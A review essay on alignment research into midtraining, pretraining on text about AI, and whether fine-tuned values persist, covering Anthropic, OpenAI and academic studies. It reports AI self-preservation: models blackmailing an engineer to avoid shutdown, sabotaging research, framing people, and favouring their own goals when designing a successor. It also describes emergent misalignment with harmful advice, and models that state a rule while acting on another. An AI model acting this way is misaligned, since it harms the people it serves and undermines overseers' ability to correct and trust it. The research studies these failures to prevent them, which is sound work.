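In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests in which an AI agent read a fictional company's email and learned that the person planning to shut it down was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for this behaviour in the Claude 4 models. Training meant to make the models helpful and harmless might have rewarded it by accident, it might have been a side effect of training for other abilities, or the safety training might have left a gap where the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining.

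They now think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, without any cases of the model using tools on its own. They suggest that the model treated the email scenario's prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what its pretraining text led it to expect from an AI character. The small linear networks similarly kept their pretrained weights wherever the fine-tuning data did not constrain them.

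In a scenario where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the prompt called it Claude than when it used another, randomly chosen name. The safety training was apparently tied to the Claude character and had less effect under a different name. But the model still misbehaved quite often when called Claude, and the test doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from.

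A second experiment changed the base model's expectations directly. The researchers trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail, and then fine-tuned it on general chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one given the same fine-tuning without the stories. This shows that expectations about AI affect behaviour, though a remedy can work without addressing the original cause.

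The researchers also found that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, even in a model without special preparation. They take this as evidence against the other two explanations. However, this run used only tasks that target harmlessness, so it can't rule out a side effect of training on coding or other abilities.

### Giving reasons for the right action

Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 to reduce its misaligned actions in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). They generated thousands of similar scenarios that tempted an AI to misbehave, and trained the model on the responses in which the AI did nothing wrong. The average rate of misaligned actions in the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

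They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect human decisions. These responses more often discussed the ethical reasons for the AI's choice. They removed the instructions before training, so the model saw only the responses.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
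| AI resists temptation and discusses its reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of temptation scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens, even though the AI in it only gave advice instead of acting. This depended on a final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%, so the topic of the conversations did little by itself. But the rewritten responses may have differed in more than their reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

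Success on advice data is also more convincing because the data is unlike the tests. A model trained on scenarios that resemble a test may learn a narrow rule, much as an image classifier may pass an ordinary test by relying on the grass. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial temptations, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment.

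Kutasov and colleagues next taught the constitution through midtraining. A large set of documents about it, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In some of the stories, an AI character handled criticism or set boundaries in a difficult conversation. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

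The documents taught facts about the constitution better than the same content in chat format. The researchers suggest that this is because a base model has learned facts from documents before, while chat data mainly teaches it how to use the facts it has learned. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, so they had not fully adopted the character.

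### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed the pretraining text itself. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model had ordinary text, and another had text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. For two more models, artificial documents about AI made up about 1% of the text. The AIs in one set of documents behaved well in high-stakes situations, and those in the other set behaved badly.

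The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
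|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of AIs behaving well worked better than removing discussion of AI. Removing it may leave a model with little information about what an AI should do when tempted to misbehave, whereas the added documents describe the temptation and explain why the AI resisted it.

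The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the same conversations and pairs of better and worse responses. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI.

The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model, though more misaligned than the one trained on documents about aligned AI. It improved on the ordinary model even though its base model had been the most misaligned of the four. Tice and colleagues suggest that frequent exposure to a bad behaviour early in training makes that behaviour easier for fine-tuning to target. But documents about misaligned AI could still leave a model more misaligned after fine-tuning if they appeared only late in its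 training.

Good examples also worked when they came late. In one comparison, the rate after fine-tuning was 13.2% for a model trained on documents about aligned AI throughout pretraining, and 15.2% for one given such documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end. Half of those tokens were artificial.

These results come from a narrow test. There were about 2,800 documents of each kind for every covered question, so the models had been trained on many very similar situations. However, their improvement on the other questions shows that they had not merely memorised answers. The models were too small for realistic agent tests. The researchers trained only one model on each mixture and did not use reinforcement learning.

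Fiction without such scenarios did much worse. One set of stories included a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful, loyal AI companion. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the words in stories describe plot and scenery, and that models of this size may be unable to apply lessons from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes decisions.

### A larger model with more training afterwards

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test from March 2026 that used the same collection of documents. The researchers compared three versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The first was midtrained on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, the second on as much text about misaligned AI, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then learned to reason through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and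 similar tasks, with no safety training.

On the two-choice questions, the model trained on documents about aligned AI did best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions that the documents did not cover.

The two midtrained models had similar scores on all but two of the chat tests. The model that had read about aligned AI did better on a blackmail scenario, while the one that had read about misaligned AI did better on a benchmark that measures concern for human wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the model without midtraining on every chat test. On agent tests, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, all three had about the same average score.

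OpenAI suggests that any discussion of misalignment, good or bad, may make the subject more salient to a model and so help it learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning. In the terms used for grammar tasks, such documents might make the difference between aligned and misaligned actions easier to extract. This could also explain why documents about misaligned AI left the smaller model with a better final result than ordinary text did, but neither team measured how easy the difference was to extract. OpenAI also raises the possibility that midtrained models are better at recognising tests.

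### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Added documents | Later training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | About 5.5 billion tokens of AI scenarios | Conversations and preferences, with some safety data | Two-choice questions |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens from the same collection | Reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety data | Two-choice questions, chats and agent tasks |
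| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about the constitution, and stories | General chats, followed in some runs by reinforcement learning on harmlessness | Agent tasks, questions about values and a broad assessment |

Much of the apparent conflict between OpenAI and Tice and colleagues comes from differences in their tests. Both found an effect on questions close to the documents, but only OpenAI also ran tests that were much less similar to them. Kutasov and colleagues found large gains on agent tasks that their documents did not describe, which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's results. Their results and OpenAI's do partly agree on blackmail, where OpenAI's midtrained models did substantially better than the one without midtraining.

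Later training could account for some of the difference. Behaviour improved during reinforcement learning on all of OpenAI's chat tests except blackmail, so midtraining may have had less to add. OpenAI also gave its models no examples of good behaviour that could build on the documents. In agent tests like Anthropic's, Li and colleagues found that midtraining plus fine-tuning on such examples reduced misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced them nearly as much, although fine-tuning alone matched the combination in the second model when there was enough data that included reasoning.

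The content of the documents may matter too. OpenAI's documents described what an AI did in particular scenarios, whereas Anthropic's explained the character and principles that should lead to such actions. Nobody has compared the two kinds in the same model with the same later training. Geodesic Research, the group that produced *Alignment Pretraining*, notes that Anthropic did not publish enough detail for others to replicate its work. Geodesic now calls its own method "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through the training used in commercial products.

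The effects of midtraining can also wear off. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a model with 8 billion weights scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals after training on about 3,000 documents, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison was uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, but that makes the loss more striking. In the Dispatch experiments in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a small amount of conflicting fine-tuning data overrode midtraining.

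### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed the much larger amount of data used in pretraining as a general reason why training on values might not last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they define elasticity as the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretraining behaviour when it is trained further. Its two parts are resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to that behaviour quickly. Elasticity differs from loss of plasticity, which affects new learning.

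In this argument, a language model is a program for compressing text. If the model gives the next token a probability of *p*, the token takes −log₂ *p* bits to store. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1000 takes about 10. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length, so a model that predicts a text well has a low rate for it.

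Suppose a model compresses its pretraining data and a much smaller set of alignment data together. Ji and colleagues ask what happens when a little new data joins the mixture. Their theorem states that, up to a constant factor,

*change for the alignment data = k × change for the pretraining data*

where *k* is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. With a trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 million tokens of alignment data, *k* is 10,000. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the softer spring stretches further, and a small dataset is like a soft spring.

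The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the datasets are independent, that response frequencies follow the same heavy-tailed distribution in each, and that the model compresses all the data at once. Real training instead goes through the datasets in turn and usually gives the most recent one more influence than its size suggests.

There is also a problem with the direction of the changes. Ji and colleagues prove that a "normalized compression rate" rises for both datasets, and they interpret this as worse compression. But they define this quantity as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise means better compression. The proof also drops a term that is as large as the final result for the pretraining data. An exact calculation under the same assumptions, for a very small amount of new data, gives

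*change for the alignment data = −k × change for the pretraining data*

The factor of *k* is right, but the minus sign means the pretraining data becomes slightly harder to compress while the alignment data becomes easier to compress. This happens because unrelated new data dilutes the pretraining data, which otherwise dominates the model's predictions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that new data damages alignment more than pretraining, so the case for elasticity depends on experiments.

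### Resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies on responses from later copies, and later copies on responses from earlier ones. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's responses gave a lower training error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets.

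Some differences in error were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were as small as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The error also depends on how predictable the responses are. If the earlier copies gave less varied responses, training on them would give a lower error even without any tendency to return to what pretraining taught.

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more examples of the first kind started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower after the second round of training. The decline was steep at first and then slowed. Ji and colleagues explain this by saying that the models quickly returned to their pretraining behaviour and then resisted moving beyond it.

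The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in copies of one model that had been pretrained on more text. Elasticity could explain the effect of longer pretraining, but so could the growing sensitivity to weight changes that Springer and colleagues found. The negative examples themselves also push the model away from its positive training, so a fast decline does not show that the model is returning to its pretrained behavior.

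### Is pretraining what pulls a model back?

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without referring to the size of the pretraining data. They split each change in a model's behaviour into a driving force, which comes from the new training data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current responses. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

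*−P × C₊ + (1 − P) × C₋*

*P* is the probability of an aligned response. *C₊* and *C₋* measure how concentrated the aligned and misaligned responses are. Each is 1 if the model has only one way to continue a response of that kind, and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ways. A negative force pulls the model away from alignment.

Suppose a model gives aligned responses 90% of the time and has ten equally likely ways to continue a misaligned one. If it always continues an aligned response in the same way, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it also has ten equally likely ways to continue an aligned response, the force is only −0.08. A model that has learned one stock refusal should therefore lose its alignment faster than one that has learned to refuse in many ways.

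The experiments support this prediction. Huang and colleagues trained models on safe responses that ranged from a fixed template to many different styles, then fine-tuned them on other data. Among models that were equally safe before this fine-tuning, those trained on less varied responses lost their safety faster, even when the new data had nothing to do with safety.

Models trained to give harmful responses also rebounded, returning to normal after a few steps of training on harmless data. In both directions, the return was rapid no matter how long the earlier training had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues had found a faster decline after more training.

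A further experiment by Huang and colleagues showed that a model can return to its original behaviour and still keep some trace of its fine-tuning. They trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until their scores were close to where they started, and then taught the behaviour again. Models relearned it faster if they had originally trained on it for longer. A pull towards pretraining alone would not explain this, because models whose scores matched after the reversal relearned at different speeds. The trace can be harmful, since a model that seems to have recovered from misaligned training may need only a few training steps to become misaligned again.

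The theory assumes that training on one example affects other examples in roughly the same way throughout training, an assumption similar to the lazy regime. The researchers checked the patterns the theory predicts but could not measure the two forces directly in large models.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured whether fine-tuning safety-trained models on harmless instructions moves them closer to their pretrained versions. They trained some models on the examples that called for the largest weight changes and others on examples that called for moderate changes. The first group's predictions ended closer to the pretrained model's and further from the safety-trained model's. In one model, attacks designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 2.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 5.8% after training on the moderate-change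 examples, and 18.4% after training on the largest-change examples.

This is more direct evidence of a return to pretraining, but the movement may partly reflect a change in style, because many of the demanding examples had very short answers and the safety-trained models usually give longer ones. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the demanding examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values. They found only modest effects, and only in the last layer.

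If pretraining determines the behaviour a model returns to, changing the pretraining text should change that behaviour. Tice and colleagues reported such a result in an earlier online summary of *Alignment Pretraining*. When they fine-tuned their finished assistants further on harmless data, the models moved back towards the misalignment rates they had shown after midtraining. Models trained on realistic or added text about misaligned AI became more misaligned, while those trained on only positive text about AI became more aligned.

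## Two motives that fit the same training examples

Even in the situations it covers, fine-tuning may not determine which motive a model learns, because its examples can fit more than one. If honest answers always please users in training, a model might learn either to be honest or to please users. Baines and colleagues tested whether midtraining can determine the motive, and whether the effect lasts when a few fine-tuning examples favour the other one.

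### Assigning crews to trade runs

The main task, Dispatch, is set in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, called runs. A clerk that maximises profit picks the crew with the lowest total quote, because the payment for each run is fixed. A clerk that follows the charter applies rules that don't depend on price. A crew qualifies for a run if its skill at least matches the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, and then to the one with the lowest registry rank.

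Training had three stages. For midtraining, language models wrote about 47,000 documents for each motive, such as manuals, memos and incident reports. One copy of a base model trained on documents about clerks that follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks that maximise profit. Both also trained on an equal amount of ordinary text, and a control copy trained only on ordinary text. Next, all the copies trained on general instructions and answers. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 dockets, which list the runs and the available crews, paired with the correct assignments without reasons.

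In one training docket, a run needs three sailors for five days, has a difficulty of 4 and requires tide timing. All five crews have that specialty, and none has done more than two runs that week.

| Crew | Skill | Mobilisation fee | Sailors' pay | Specialty fee | Total quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 40 | 300 | 65 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 235 | 225 | 50 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 245 | 450 | 100 | 795 |
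| Jorra | 2 | 245 | 525 | 45 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 105 | 675 | 110 | 890 |

Only Kest is skilled enough, so Kest gets the run under the charter. Kest is also the cheapest, so choosing Kest fits both motives. Every docket in the ambiguous training set was like this.

If Kest's mobilisation fee were 400 coins instead of 40, Kest's quote would be 765 and the cheapest crew would be Uvara at 510, but the charter would still require Kest. Baines and colleagues tested the models on dockets like this, where the two motives favour different crews. On average, the charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one, as it does in this example.

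### Changing 164 examples

The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion weights. Before training on the dockets, the copy trained on charter documents chose the charter's crew on 33% of test runs and often gave no readable answer. After training on the ambiguous dockets, it chose the charter's crew on 90% of runs, compared with 37% for the control. The dockets gave no reason to prefer the charter, so the difference must come from the charter documents.

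The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 training dockets, or 2%, with dockets where the motives differ and the answer is the cheapest crew. Charter choices fell from 90% to 13%. They also tried the reverse on the copy with profit documents, adding 164 dockets that favour the charter to its training. Its choices of the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for answers that named the charter's crew and the second is for answers that named the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

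| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous dockets only | 2% favour cost | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Neither | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

The copy with profit documents still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew, although Baines and colleagues describe the change as a reversal in both directions. Both preferences did reverse in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model. The copy with profit documents went from choosing the cheapest crew 84% of the time to 17%, and the other copy went from choosing the charter's crew 75% of the time to 5%.

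Comparison with the control shows how much of each preference came from the documents. In GLM, the charter documents raised charter choices by 53 percentage points after ambiguous dockets, but by only 8 when 2% of the dockets favoured cost. The profit documents raised choices of the cheapest crew by 37 points, both after ambiguous dockets and when 2% favoured the charter. So the conflicting dockets changed the behaviour of the copy given profit documents without reducing the documents' effect. In Gemma, the effect of the profit documents shrank from 37 points to 6. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the lasting effect in GLM may be due to chance.

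Training on more charter documents did little to preserve charter choices. The copies in the table were trained on 190 million tokens of these documents, counting repeats. With 1 billion tokens, GLM still made the charter choice only 17% of the time after the 164 conflicting dockets.

The 164 conflicting dockets also made the model more sensitive to price. After training on ambiguous dockets, the copy with charter documents kept choosing the charter's crew even when that crew became much more expensive. After training that included the conflicting dockets, it chose the charter's crew much less often as the price difference grew.

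The large effect of so few dockets is less surprising given which rule fits them. In the terms used for grammar tasks, they are separating evidence, and all of them favour cost. Picking the cheapest crew matches the training answer on every docket, while following the charter matches it on 98%. A model that picks the cheapest crew has therefore learned the rule that best fits its fine-tuning data, even if the developers consider the 164 answers that conflict with the charter to be mistakes.

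In another experiment, midtraining had a better chance to decide the outcome because both rules fitted the data equally well. Ten per cent of the dockets favoured the charter, 10% favoured cost, and the rest fitted both. Most of the effect of the midtraining documents disappeared in this experiment too.

### Is cost simply the easier motive?

Models may favor the cheapest crew because cost is a simpler rule, or because ordinary pretraining text contains so many examples of people saving money. Finding the cheapest crew takes some arithmetic and one comparison, while applying the charter can take seven checks in a fixed order. Two results give some support to this explanation. After training on ambiguous dockets, the GLM control chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, chose the cheapest crew about 80% of the time regardless of its documents.

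But the control moved towards the charter as easily as towards cost. Its charter choices rose from 37% to 77% with 164 dockets favouring the charter, and its choices of the cheapest crew rose from 55% to 92% with 164 favouring cost. The charter evidently isn't too complex for a model of this size to adopt from a few examples.

The control's slight preference for cost also depends on the prices, which the researchers adjusted. When the quotes were close together, models tended to follow the charter over cost, so the researchers widened the range until the cheapest crew stood out clearly. They also set the prices so that control models would choose roughly evenly between the two motives. With smaller price differences, the control might have preferred the charter. The preference also varied between runs. An earlier GLM control, trained with a slightly different method and on less text, chose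 the charter's crew 53% of the time and the cheapest 40%.

Simplicity or familiarity may therefore influence which motive the model learns when the training examples fit both. But neither explains why a few conflicting examples have such a large effect, because the effect occurred whichever motive those examples favored.

### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

Developers can't demonstrate every principle in fine-tuning, so they hope that a model will also apply those it knows only from documents. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the seven charter rules, the limit on weekly runs and the tie-break on deferrals, out of the fine-tuning dockets. No training docket depended on the run limit. Kest, for example, had done two runs that week, one short of disqualification.

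This time, every training docket favoured the charter over cost. The control and the copy midtrained on charter documents both learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On test dockets that depended on the other two rules, the documents raised charter choices from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The documents taught the models something about these rules, but even GLM, the larger model, failed to follow them almost half the time.

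About half of the charter documents worked through an example with named crews and a final decision. The rest described the practice without following a case to a decision. When the researchers replaced the worked examples for the two missing rules with more descriptions, the gain from midtraining shrank. They report that it fell "by a factor of 0.73" in GLM and 0.35 in Gemma. These figures could be either the share of the gain that was lost or the share that remained.

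The result is clearer for Gemma 3 12B, in a test that removed the worked examples for all seven rules before fine-tuning the model on ambiguous dockets. The model made Charter choices 65% of the time with the usual documents, 37% with descriptions only, and 22% in the control. So documents can affect a model's motive without demonstrating it, but much of their effect in this test came from the demonstrations.

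### Python 4

A second test used Python 4, a fictional version of Python with eight unusual rules. The fine-tuning examples showed four of them, such as ending every line with two semicolons and counting list positions from 1. The other four appeared only in the midtraining documents. They included writing AND and OR in capitals, and making a negative position remove an item from a list instead of counting back from the end.

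The researchers then gave the models problems that each called for one particular rule. The table shows how often the models used that rule before fine-tuning and after 256 and 1,024 training examples.

| Model | Demonstrated rules | Rules only in documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% → 81% → 83% | 48% → 25% → 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% → 91% → 88% | 60% → 59% → 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% → 90% → 91% | 75% → 68% → 50% |

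Controls almost never used the undemonstrated rules, so the models must have learned them from the documents. But fine-tuning on the other four rules made the models use the undemonstrated ones less, although the training included nothing against them. Baines and colleagues found this surprising. The models may have learned to imitate code that lacked these features. The effect varied between rules. In GLM, the use of capitals for AND and OR fell from 65% to 22%, while the use of underscores in large numbers, another undemonstrated rule, rose slightly.

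A test of whether the code worked would not have shown the decline. After fine-tuning, the models solved more of the problems whose reference solutions used an undemonstrated rule, but they nearly always used a workaround, such as multiplying two matrices without Python 4's special operator for it.

### Learning the task from rewards

All the results so far come from training on correct answers. Baines and colleagues also trained Gemma 4 26B with reinforcement learning on ambiguous dockets. To get a model that could already reason, they midtrained the base version and added the resulting weight changes to the public assistant version.

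When this model trained on correct answers, the charter documents raised charter choices over the control by 34 points according to the paper's text, or by 20 according to its full table of results. With reinforcement learning and no visible reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and all the copies behaved roughly the same way, choosing the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time.

The training method may explain some of this. On an ambiguous docket, a correct choice earns the same reward whichever motive produced it, so reinforcement learning may strengthen whatever the model already does most often. Before training on dockets, the copy with charter documents already chose the cheapest crew 32% of the time and the charter's crew 26% of the time. The comparison with the control was also uneven, because this copy had 190 million tokens of documents while the control's midtraining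 was matched to only 50 million.

When the models could reason before answering, the charter documents gave a moderate advantage even without reinforcement learning, and adding reinforcement learning reduced that advantage slightly. In their reasoning, the models often used the charter's rules to narrow down the crews, sometimes in the exact words of the midtraining documents, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

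A reasoning model did somewhat better in the Python 4 test. During reinforcement learning on the four demonstrated rules, its use of those rules rose above 70%. Its use of the other four also rose, but levelled off at about 20%.

### Stating the charter while choosing the cheapest crew

A developer might check which motive a model has learned by asking it. Baines and colleagues asked two GLM copies that had trained on the same charter documents. One had then trained only on ambiguous dockets and made the charter choice 90% of the time, while the other had trained on the mixture with 164 conflicting dockets and made it 13% of the time.

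They gave both copies a multiple-choice quiz on all seven rules and asked them how they would pick a crew. They also asked how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether the copies would apply the charter's rules in unrelated settings. Other questions set a rule against profit. In one, a fairness policy entitles a supplier to the next order, but another supplier is cheaper. The two copies scored almost the same on all these tests. Both knew the charter and endorsed it about equally often.

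The conflicting dockets had therefore changed how the model assigned crews without noticeably changing what it said about the charter, so an interview alone could not have distinguished the two copies. The similar answers do not show that the model was hiding its motive, because fine-tuning consisted only of assignments and did not train the model to answer questions differently.

In tests with Gemma 3 27B, a midtrained model that had learned the charter didn't follow it significantly more often when a prompt told it to act as an AI dispatcher, or named the charter and told it to follow it. Only a prompt that set out the charter in full clearly increased how often the model's choices followed it.

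### Firmer effects in other studies

Dispatch is an artificial task with one-line answers, and Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once. They also relied on published methods, and AI companies may have better ones. Other studies from 2026 suggest that midtraining can be more robust than it was in Dispatch, at least when later training doesn't oppose it.

Baines and colleagues found some of this evidence when they repeated experiments by Li and colleagues. They midtrained Qwen2.5, a model with 32 billion weights, on documents about the values it should have, fine-tuned it on answers that reflect those values, and tested it as an agent. It took misaligned actions in 6% of cases, compared with 44% after the same fine-tuning without the documents. When they replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with answers that went against the values, the rates rose to 31% with the documents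 and 65% without them.

The documents thus still halved the rate of misaligned actions, whereas in Dispatch the same share of conflicting examples removed most of the benefit of the charter documents. But when 20% of the answers conflicted, the midtrained Qwen2.5's rate was back at 67%, about the same as before either kind of training. Another model, Qwen3, returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the answers conflicted.

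They also repeated a test by Li and colleagues in which documents give a model a reason for the preferences that fine-tuning teaches. Documents might strengthen a value by themselves, or they might change what the model learns from fine-tuning. To isolate the second effect, Baines and colleagues calculated

*(gain from documents with fine-tuning) − (gain from documents without it)*

Across six models and two values, this difference was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases, marginally positive in one, and too small to distinguish from zero in the other five.

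O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a model on documents to limit what it would later learn from bad examples. In the documents, AIs gave harmful advice or otherwise misbehaved only in a special mode with an invented name. The researchers then fine-tuned the 120-billion-weight model on risky advice, using prompts that placed it in this mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same fine-tuning and prompts but not the documents.

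The method also worked when reinforcement learning rewarded dangerous advice. With the broadest set of documents, every run kept the behaviour almost entirely within the special mode. But the same settings were less effective in models with 30 and 550 billion weights. In the 120-billion-weight model, a prompt that mentioned a "quarantine mode" without the invented name raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. Openly requesting harmful advice in the fine-tuning prompts, a simpler method that needs no midtraining, reduced risky advice further.

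In *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) built on Li and colleagues' approach, using Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. They report that the traits held up in situations unlike the training data, but credit this to fine-tuning on chats. According to Baines and colleagues, *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho and colleagues, 2026) found benefits in several settings, with weaker effects when a model had to resist pressure or conflict.

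Much of the disagreement may come from whether later training supports the documents, which may also explain why *Teaching Claude Why* and OpenAI's test had different results. Preparing a model more thoroughly may still not be enough when rewards directly oppose its principles. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that teaching a model a constitution through documents, examples and rewards at best slowed it in learning to break the rules when it was rewarded for doing so.

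## Training one value and changing others

In the Dispatch experiments, the training examples left a model's motive open. Fine-tuning can also teach exactly the behaviour in its examples and still change unrelated behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated situations emergent misalignment.

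Shared features could explain why training one value changes others. If a feature that helps a model write insecure code also affects its advice, strengthening the feature changes both. Pretraining might create such a link if the same kinds of writers produce insecure code and malicious advice. A similar link could help a developer who wants to teach a good trait.

### How far bad behaviour spreads

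Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight public models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions from the same field as the training data. The score for each behaviour is

*(rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)*

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives a score of 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so the bad answers caused the spread, rather than fine-tuning itself.

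The extreme results for Ministral and Qwen3.8 may partly reflect the method. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The fine-tuning method left parts of Qwen3.8's unusual design unchanged. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

### What the earlier model contributes

If existing links in a model cause the spread, the model's state before the narrow fine-tuning should help predict where the bad behaviour appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared base models with narrowly fine-tuned assistants, question by question. On sets of 1,414 and 320 questions, the correlation between the two models' harmlessness scores averaged 0.30. The fine-tuned assistants tended to do badly on the questions that the base models had handled badly, but this correlation accounts for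 only about 9% of the variation.

Activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text, predicted more. Zhang and colleagues could account for 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores using activations from before the narrow fine-tuning. Some of this predictive power may come from differences between the questions, since any model probably gives more harmful answers to questions about weapons.

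Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a simpler measure. Before the harmful training, they calculated how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average activations for the harmful training prompts. After the training, the models gave more harmful answers to test prompts that were closer to that average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models without harmful training.

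That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest. The starting models had also already been trained as assistants, so their activations reflected safety training as well as pretraining.

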